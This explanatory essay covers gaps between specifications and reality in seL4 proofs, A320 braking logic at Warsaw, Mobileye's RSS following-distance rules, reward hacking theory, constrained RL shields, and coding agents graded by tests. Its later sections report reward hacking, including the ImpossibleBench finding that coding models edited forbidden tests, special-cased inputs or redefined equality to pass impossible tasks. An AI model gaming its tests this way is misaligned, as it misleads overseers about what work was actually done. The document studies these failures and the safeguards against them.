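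When people stop writing proofs, they may also lose a way of finding mistakes in the specification. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the top-level specification and 200 to the more detailed one, and around half of these corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design. People who work on a proof for months come to understand the specification well, and they can become suspicious when a step is too easy to prove. An agent whose only task is to get a proof accepted has no reason to report that the theorem was trivial. Developers could assign other agents to look for trivial theorems, but a person would still have to decide what the program was supposed to do.

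Deciding how software should behave is much harder for most applications than for encryption. As Cade Metz of the *New York Times* observes, somebody must specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

Some of the time saved could go into testing the specifications themselves. Mutation testing, which repeats the proof for every altered program, was rarely practical when one proof took years. With agents, a team could try thousands of faulty versions, including every bug it has fixed, and see which ones still satisfy the specification. Some of those would involve questions that the designers had never settled.

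## Braking rules in airliners and self-driving cars

Signal's encryption library works on numbers already in memory, but a program that controls a vehicle has to act on facts about the outside world, such as whether an aircraft has landed or how hard the car ahead can brake. It can't observe these facts directly, so it uses sensor readings and fixed estimates instead. These readings and estimates are part of the trusted base of any proof about the program, and a wrong one creates an environment gap even if nobody is looking for a loophole.

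### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in a storm and ran off the end of the runway. The Airbus A320 had three ways to slow down. Ground spoilers, panels on top of the wings, rise to reduce lift and add drag. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. The wheel brakes work best once the spoilers have put the aircraft's weight on its wheels.

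According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the software let the pilots use the spoilers and reversers only under these conditions:

```
ground spoilers:    each main landing gear carries at least 6,300 kg,
                    or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots
thrust reversers:   each main landing gear carries at least 6,300 kg
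```

The main landing gears are the two sets of wheels under the wings. The software checked whether the shock absorber on each side was compressed, which takes a load of about 6,300 kg. Under a separate condition, the wheel brakes worked only once the wheels reached 80 percent of a speed calculated by the brake computer.

The crew had heard warnings of *windshear*, a sudden change in the wind that can cut an aircraft's lift just above the ground, so they took the usual precaution of approaching 20 knots faster. Peter Ladkin's notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explain that if the expected loss of airspeed never comes, the aircraft reaches the runway too fast and its wings keep holding it up. The storm had also shifted the wind behind the aircraft. At touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the landing limit of 10.

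The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The flight recorder did not register the left gear until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The load condition was not met until then, because although it required only 12.6 tonnes on the main wheels, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, each side had to carry its share. The wheel-speed condition was not met either because, according to an account from the University of Bielefeld, the tyres carried so little weight that they slid over the water on the runway instead of spinning up.

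The pilots tried the wheel brakes and pulled the reverser levers, but they could not override the software. A second-by-second table in the copy of the report published by the University of Bielefeld (1996) shows the spoilers fully raised two seconds after the left gear registered touchdown, and full reverse thrust three seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

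The effect of the delay can be roughly estimated from the table. From the moment the left gear registered until the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 metres per second each second. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop from its first touch, and it had 2,030. Immediate braking might have just kept it on the runway, but the margin is too small to be sure. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could still have abandoned the landing, and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor.

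The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and its report describes no fault in the software. A proof that the spoilers and reversers obeyed their conditions would have held throughout the landing. The mistake was to assume that an aircraft on the runway will soon press down on both sets of wheels or set them spinning. That is nearly always true, but it can fail when an aircraft lands fast, in a crosswind or on a flooded runway. These conditions tend to occur together, because one storm can cause all three, and they are also when an aircraft most needs its brakes.

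### Why the lock was there

The load and wheel-speed conditions were both used to establish that the aircraft was on the ground. The software had to check this because deploying spoilers or reversers in flight can be fatal. In May 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. That accident involved a different aircraft and a different fault, but it helps explain why designers might prefer a lock that sometimes opens late to one that sometimes opens early.

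The commission recommended that Airbus study a way for pilots to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the software's conditions. Regulators later required a narrower change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), which followed a 1996 French order, made American operators activate a function that partly raises the spoilers when only one main landing gear is compressed. The FAA directive cites the risk of slow braking in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways, and does not mention Warsaw. The FAA estimated the cost at $1,020 per aircraft.

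The new rule lets the spoilers rise only partway when one landing gear is compressed, because that is weaker evidence of a landing than two compressed gears. If the aircraft has landed, the loss of lift should help press the other gear down and meet the condition for raising the spoilers fully. If it hasn't, it loses less lift than it would with the spoilers fully raised. Engineers could have written this rule before 1993, since it uses a signal the aircraft already had, but they would have had to foresee that an aircraft could land on one side and stay that way for nine seconds.

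An accident at Hamburg shows the danger of accepting too little evidence that an aircraft has landed. On 1 March 2008, according to FlightGlobal, another Lufthansa A320 was landing in a strong crosswind when its left main gear briefly touched the runway. The software switched from "flight" to "ground" mode, which halved how far the pilots could move the ailerons (the surfaces that control banking). The aircraft was in the air again almost at once and banked 23 degrees to the left. Both pilots pushed their sticks fully to the right, but a wingtip still struck the ground. German investigators recommended that Airbus make sure ground mode engages only when the aircraft is on the ground. Airbus replied that the limit was there to stop pilots from overcorrecting during touchdown. The change to the spoilers played no part in the accident, because this rule governed the ailerons. But contact by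 one landing gear, which had not been enough to start the braking at Warsaw, was enough at Hamburg to reduce the control that the pilots still needed.

Two computers on the same aircraft can register different answers to whether it has landed. Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop* describes an A320 whose crew selected reverse thrust and then decided to take off again. Each engine's computer would close its reverser only if it registered that the aircraft was on the ground. The left landing gear bounced at that moment, and the computers took their readings at slightly different times, so one registered "ground" and closed its reverser while the other registered "flight" and left its reverser open. The open reverser made the aircraft veer left as it climbed, but the crew shut down the affected engine and landed safely. AeroInside's *TAP A320 at Copenhagen on Apr 8th 2022,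 reverser opened on TOGA* identifies the flight.

Airbus's procedures forbid pilots from taking off again after selecting reverse thrust, and the designers could reasonably have expected them to comply. But when Airbus analysed 3.4 million flights, it found that crews broke this rule about once a month. It planned to have new software ready for some of the affected engines in 2025. FlightGlobal reported after an accident during pilot training at Tallinn that Airbus was also making the spoiler computers more robust against a bouncing landing gear.

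### A following distance with a proof

A self-driving car depends on facts that are even harder to sense, such as what other drivers are about to do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed formal driving rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

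They argue that test driving cannot establish the level of safety people will want. Human driving causes roughly one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. They also think simulation doesn't solve the problem, because checking that a simulator matches real traffic is as hard as checking the car.

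RSS requires that the car never *cause* an accident. A rule that it never be in one would be impossible to keep, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it. Under the five informal rules of RSS, the car must not hit the vehicle in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it cannot see far, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. The fifth rule matters because a car that followed only the first four could let an avoidable crash happen whenever somebody else was to blame.

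The first rule becomes a formula for the minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car speeds up during its response time and then brakes until it stops.

```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

d        minimum safe gap (0 if the result is negative)
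v_r      speed of the rear car
v_f      speed of the front car
ρ        response time of the rear car
a        greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
b_min    least braking by the rear car after the response time
b_max    greatest braking by the front car
```

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s²:

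```
rear car, response:    30·1 + ½·3·1²            =   31.50 m
rear car, braking:     (30 + 3·1)² / (2·4)      =  136.13 m
front car, braking:    30² / (2·8)              =   56.25 m
minimum gap:           31.50 + 136.13 − 56.25   =  111.38 m
```

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than d. The rear car may then accelerate by no more than a during the response time, after which it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again while the gap is unsafe.

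The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision works by induction. The rear car starts from a safe gap. Before the two cars can touch, the gap has to shrink to d. By definition, d is just enough for the rear car to stop in time if it responds as prescribed. So the cars cannot collide before the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops, after which the same argument applies again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that the full set of rules, which also covers lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, prevents all accidents if every road user follows it and the assumptions hold.

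They wrote the proof for human readers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the rules themselves were not written in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. It translated some of them into a logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then used a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to verify that cars following the rules do not collide in the direction of travel. The method also turns the verified model into code, along with monitors that measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulation. These monitors address the environment gap because they can reveal when a simulated car moves in a way the model doesn't allow, but they don't check whether the simulation matches a real road.

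### What the gap assumes

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 111 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 83 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 123 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 157 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 168 m |

The rear car's braking depends on its tyres and the road, so b_min is in effect an assumption about grip. Suppose the car keeps a gap of 111 metres because its software assumes it can brake at 4 m/s², but the road is wet and it can brake at only 3 m/s². If the front car then brakes as hard as the model allows, the rear car hits it at 16.5 m/s, or about 59 km/h. The proof is still valid, but only for a car that has the assumed grip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow. The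 software then has to detect the road conditions, just as the A320's software had to detect a landing.

The formula also assumes that the software knows both cars' speeds and the actual gap between them. If the front car is travelling at 25 m/s but the sensors report 30, the software calculates a safe gap of 111 metres when the car needs 129. If the sensors miss the front car, the software has no gap to check.

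Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat such errors separately, by having at least two independent systems detect every object. This greatly reduces the testing needed. If each system misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving data would be enough to validate their design. But heavy rain can degrade several kinds of sensor at once, and then multiplying the two rates greatly underestimates how often both systems fail together. The A320's spoiler rule also had two ways to detect a landing that seemed independent, and both failed in the same storm. Later researchers have tried to make the rules themselves account for uncertain perception. One example is PURSS, a version of RSS cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive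 Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations.

The remaining assumption is that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car is able to brake, and good tyres on a dry road can exceed that limit. If the front car exceeds it, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Under RSS the rear car would not be at fault, which helps settle blame but does not protect the people inside.

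### Strict settings and usable driving

The obvious remedy is to assume the worst, but the longer gaps this requires reduce how much traffic a road can carry. If b_max is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. In the example, a lane of 5-metre cars moving at 30 m/s carries about 1,660 cars an hour with gaps of 60 metres, the two-second gap that many drivers learn. It carries about 930 with gaps of 111 metres and about 620 with gaps of 168 metres. Other drivers are also tempted to move into long gaps, and each time the car behind has to drop back.

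A car that never left its parking space would satisfy the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are aware of this and list usefulness as one of three goals for RSS. For example, they reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if no other driver has to adjust, because it would block traffic in most countries. But the proof covers only safety, and whether the car makes reasonable progress depends on the settings and the rest of the driving software.

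Their third goal, that engineers can efficiently verify a car's compliance, also influenced the rules. RSS evaluates the other vehicles one at a time. Each sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the lowest limit applies. A rule that also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind might sometimes prevent a crash, but it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. The software would then have to evaluate all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof.

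Better equipment eases the trade-off. A computer usually responds faster than a person, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect self-driving cars to brake more effectively too. A response time of half a second alone shortens the gap in the example by 28 metres. However, better engineering in one car improves only that car's response and braking. It cannot make the value of b_max correct, because b_max describes other vehicles.

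Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. They wrote in 2017 that the car industry had a standard for hardware and software failures, ISO 26262, but none for whether a car that works as designed makes safe decisions. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated vehicles should make about other road users. It lists the kinds of behaviour a model has to account for but does not set the values.

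Mobileye has an interest in the outcome, since an official limit on how hard other cars may brake would also limit what a manufacturer can be held responsible for. The case for setting these values publicly is still good, because each one determines how much risk road users bear in exchange for keeping traffic moving. A company that chose the values alone would be making that decision for drivers who never bought its cars.

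## Reinforcement-learning agents under constraints and shields

A reinforcement-learning agent may find any loophole that raises its score, as in the boat race, whereas the software in an airliner or in a car that follows RSS does not search for ways around its rules. Designers can respond by improving how the agent is scored or by limiting what it may do.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *stochastic* policy can choose at random, for example turning left 70 percent of the time. The *true reward* measures what the designers want, and the *proxy reward* is the score they use for training. Designers usually need a proxy because they cannot compute the true reward, but researchers can define both in a small test environment and compare them.

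Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if the two rank any two policies in opposite orders:

```
hackable:   for some policies π and π',
            proxy(π) > proxy(π')   and   true(π) < true(π')
```

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each.

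| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

Small changes in the numbers decide whether the proxy is safe, and the designers may not know the numbers.

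Even the proxy in the first row becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room, rather than always or never cleaning it. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it does more cleaning.

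Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is *trivial*, giving every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum, over every action in every state, of the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take it. By adjusting its probabilities slightly, an agent can shift those frequencies a little in any direction the environment allows. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some small shift will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best, or that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't prevent this, because small shifts are still possible.

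For finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never choose at random, a theorem shows that a safe proxy reward exists. A designer could start from the true reward and change its numbers gradually until two policies that used to have different scores first tie. The resulting proxy loses a distinction between policies but doesn't reverse one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem must also exclude sets of policies whose action frequencies all lie on a single line, because a reward can only rank those policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The theorem is of limited practical use because its construction of a safe proxy starts from the true reward.

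Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do a lot of good, although Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising nine hand-made proxies led to hacking in five cases.

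Even so, the theorem implies that an improved proxy will rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimisation. Removing a harmful action eliminates every policy that depends on it, however well that policy would have scored, and may therefore eliminate the worst ranking errors. This doesn't make the proxy unhackable, because the agent can usually still vary the probabilities of the remaining actions.

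### A bound on average cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the agent two measures, a reward to maximise and a cost to keep low:

```
maximise     expected total reward of π
subject to   expected total cost of π ≤ d
```

The cost might count collisions, and d is the highest expected cost the designers accept. Individual runs can exceed d because it limits only the average. If d is 1, a policy meets the limit even if its cost is 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other. That may be fine if the cost counts scratches, but not if it counts collisions with pedestrians.

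A common way to solve the problem is to multiply the cost by a number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and subtract the result from the reward. The training program raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below. The agent may therefore break the limit many times during training before λ is high enough. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time. A simpler version keeps λ fixed, so the agent has a reason to commit any violation that earns more reward than is subtracted for it.

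### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a fixed penalty on a simulated robot that moves around a grid of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and empty it into the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of squares that look clean to a cheap sensor, including those under a rug. This number starts at 20 and can reach 24, because the bin's square never counts. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

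Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and scored 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The other delivered dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward. The proxy scores were nearly equal, with the cheating policy's very slightly higher.

Osei then trained one agent on the proxy alone and another with a penalty. The penalty was 2 points for each unit of cost, and the robot incurred one unit whenever it covered dirt and one if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Covering a square therefore gained 1 point from the sensor and lost 2. After training, Osei ran each agent once for 40 steps on the layout it had trained on:

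| | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Squares covered | 2 | 0 |

The proxy was the same for both agents, so anyone who looked only at the sensor would have seen no difference.

The program could apply the penalty because it recorded the robot's own actions, which are easier to observe than what lies under a rug. Osei also proved that in this environment the cost accounts for the whole difference between the two rewards:

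```
rise in proxy reward = units delivered + total cost
```

A unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view must be under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot. For the agent with the penalty, the equation is 3 = 2 + 1. Since that agent covered nothing, the remaining 1 must be a unit that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei writes that the final policy was free of abandonment. For the other agent, Osei reports a rise of 2, but a proxy of 23 means a rise of 3.

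The timing of the penalty may help explain the abandoned unit. Training discounted future rewards by 5 percent per step. If the robot picked up dirt 20 steps before the end and kept it, it gained 1 point immediately, while the later penalty was worth only about 0.7 points when discounted to the time of pickup. The agent's inputs also didn't include the number of steps left. Osei attributes the missing deliveries to inefficient navigation, which could also be right.

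It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the penalty, because the agent with the penalty also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the agent without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty discouraged covering, but that the robot learned to deliver from the demonstrations. A robot could also avoid the penalty by standing still. To separate the two effects, Osei would need to train an agent with demonstrations and no penalty.

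Osei also derives a stronger guarantee, which the experiments did not test. If the program caps the total cost of each run at K, the number of units delivered is at least the rise in the proxy minus K, in every run and not just on average. The program can easily enforce a cap of zero on covering by disabling that action. Preventing abandonment is harder because by the last step it is too late. The program has to look ahead and refuse a pickup whenever the robot might not reach the bin in time.

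### How to build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield automatically from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. One example in the paper is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

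The designers first write the rule as an *automaton*, a diagram of states with arrows between them. Each state records the past events that matter to the rule, such as "the valve opened one second ago", and any sequence of events that breaks the rule leads to an error state. A second automaton describes how the environment can behave. Here, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. The model can leave out energy use, because the rule doesn't depend on it.

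The program combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment, which for the water tank has 602 states. It then works out from which states the agent can avoid the error state forever, even if the environment always does the worst thing the model allows:

```
W := all states in which the rule is unbroken
repeat
    remove from W each state where the environment can act so that
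    every action by the agent leads outside W
until there is nothing left to remove

shield: in each state, block every action that leads outside W
```

The shield for the tank does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to its limit of 100. The shield also opens the valve if the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. A simple run-time check on the level would react too late in both cases, since the valve could no longer move. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

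The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. A shield that replaces actions also works with an agent that has finished training. Designers have to leave this kind of shield in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how good it is at finding loopholes. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

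If the environment does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies. The construction counts this as a win for the agent, since no shield could prepare for behaviour its model excludes. If a faulty inlet let in 3 litres per second, for example, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. This is an environment gap, like the assumption about grip in RSS.

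Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in a grid, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game *Seaquest*. None of the shielded agents broke its rule, whereas the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. The shields rarely hurt performance and often made learning faster, partly because the agents spent less time on disastrous actions. However, the shields had perfect information. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to rely on sensors, which can be wrong.

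A shield also enforces only the rule it is given. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint while still hacking its reward. If the cleaning robot's shield only prevented collisions with walls, the robot could go on covering dirt. The shield could block that too, but only if someone wrote that into its rule.

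### Shields with uncertain models

Designers rarely know exactly how an environment behaves, and they often can't rule out accidents. Many recent shields therefore limit the probability of a violation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a budget for this probability. Suppose the budget is 5 percent over a whole run. If the agent takes an action with a 2 percent chance of an immediate violation and no violation occurs, it has about 3.1 percent left for the rest of the run, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031 is about 0.05. The shield blocks any choice that would exceed the budget.

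To apply this, the shield needs the probabilities, and estimating them from data is risky. If an action caused 2 accidents in 100 trials, its true accident rate could easily be 4 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the data to calculate a range that very probably contains the true value, and their shield assumes the worst value in that range. More data narrows the range, so the shield becomes less strict. In their experiments, this shield kept to the safety limit, which shields using single estimates sometimes broke. They guarantee that, if the range contains the true value, the chance of a violation stays below the limit. The method requires data from earlier runs or a simulator before the shielded agent can start.

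Other work relaxes different assumptions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield and the policy together as the agent gathers experience. The designers must still know every state and which states can follow from each action, but they need not know the probabilities. For instance, they must know that a robot can slip on a wet floor, but not how often it does. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment and instead uses a *critic*, a learned estimate of future risk. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is likely to be poor early in training, and its theory covers only environments without randomness.

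Model size is another difficulty, because the number of states grows quickly with each added detail. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller parts and computes their shields in parallel, for agents that can't observe the whole state of their environment. It reports faster computation with no loss of protection. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid. In one test, the robot has to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a 10 percent chance of sliding sideways. Automatic generation is convenient for research, but the model matches the simulator by construction, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a model doesn't match the real world.

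In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) address how a shield affects performance. When an agent chooses an unsafe action, many shields substitute a random safe one. Theirs simulates a few steps ahead and picks a safe action likely to lead to a good result. They report that it also works despite differences between the simulation and the environment, without more training, though again they tested it only in grids.

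Model errors matter more the further ahead an agent plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart to the theorem about proxies. Over all stochastic policies, a non-trivial model that doesn't rank policies exactly as reality does will reverse the order of some pair. The paper also calculates how large the reversal can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points. For an agent that effectively plans 10 steps ahead, the largest margin by which one policy can outscore another in the model and also trail it in reality is about 0.09 points out of a possible 10. For an agent that plans 100 steps ahead, the margin is a hundred times larger, about 9 points out of a possible 100.

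### Does the agent find the next exploit?

Many people who work with learning agents worry that a constraint removes only the exploit its designers know about, and that the agent then learns another. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this, with 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour collected from researchers across machine learning. Some of the agents gamed a flawed reward, and others broke through their developers' limits on the environment in ways the developers had thought impossible. Ofria's digital organisms had likewise got past two versions of the same check. But Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often constraints hold.

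The theorem about proxies also partly supports the worry, because after a constraint removes some policies, the proxy will usually still rank some of the remaining ones wrongly. But the theorem doesn't establish how much harm the wrongly ranked policies would do or whether training would find them.

The cleaning robot didn't replace covering with a new trick, but this is weak evidence against the worry because Osei's environment had only two tricks and the penalty applied to both. If the robot could also turn the sensor to face a clean wall, it could raise the proxy without delivering any dirt or incurring a penalty, and the equation that links the two rewards would fail. Osei accepts that the equation depends on every unit of dirt having exactly one of three fates.

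A shield does better here because its rule can describe a bad result instead of a particular trick. The rule for the water tank forbids any overflow, so the shield blocks every way of causing one that is possible in the model, including any that nobody has thought of. I think this mostly answers the worry about rules of this kind, as long as the model is accurate. If it isn't, the search for reward can make the bad result more likely. An agent that gets the most reward when the tank is nearly full will keep it nearly full, where a small error in the assumed flow is enough to cause an overflow.

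Short experiments can also miss exploits that appear later. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A constraint that seems sufficient early in training may therefore fail later, when the agent is better at the task.

A direct test would use an environment with several known exploits, constrain only some of them, train for a long time and measure the true reward throughout. Osei's gridworld would be easy to extend this way. If the agent moved on to an unconstrained exploit, the researchers could add a penalty for it and train again, to see whether the true reward improved each time or the agent just found a new way to avoid cleaning.

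## Coding agents graded by tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program until it ends the task. Developers usually grade it with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite is a partial specification, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A coding agent can often read these tests and sometimes change them, whereas the cleaning robot could only fool its sensor.

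Much of the research uses two benchmarks. SWE-bench takes real bugs from public software projects and runs tests to check whether the agent has fixed them. LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained programming problems.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

When an agent passes its tests, it can be hard to tell whether it solved the problem or found a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this by making honest success impossible. They had a language model alter the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, the wrong test appears alongside the right one:

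```
instructions:    is_prime(n) is true exactly when n is prime
original test:   is_prime(7) = true
one-off:         is_prime(7) = false
conflicting:     is_prime(7) = true   and   is_prime(7) = false
```

The prompt told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test disagreed with the description. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. For SWE-bench, the researchers also confirmed that the known correct fix failed the altered tests. The final set has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version.

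On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 48 percent. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, the rates were 54 percent for GPT-5, 50 percent for Opus 4.1 and 49 percent for OpenAI's o3. Cheating was much rarer on short problems, at 2.9 percent for GPT-5 on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent must understand a large program fairly well even to cheat in it.

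The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the prompt forbade. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, including recognising the tested input and returning the expected answer, giving different outputs for the same input on successive calls, and redefining when two values count as equal. These three methods don't change the test files, so they obey the rule literally but defeat its purpose.

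These models all date from 2025, but newer ones still cheat. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, though its set-up may differ.

### What each safeguard did

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the cheating and checked what each did to performance on the original, solvable tasks:

| Safeguard | Effect on cheating | Cost to honest work |
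|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Agents solve fewer of the original tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Stops edits but not other methods | Restores honest performance |
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not given |
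| A way to stop and report a flawed task | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, much less effect on Opus 4.1 | Relatively small loss |
| One submission instead of several | Average falls from 38% to 33% | Pass rate falls from 83% to 80% |

The best safeguard depends on how a model tends to cheat. Read-only tests were particularly effective against Opus 4.1, because it mostly cheated by editing tests, while the option to stop helped more with the OpenAI models.

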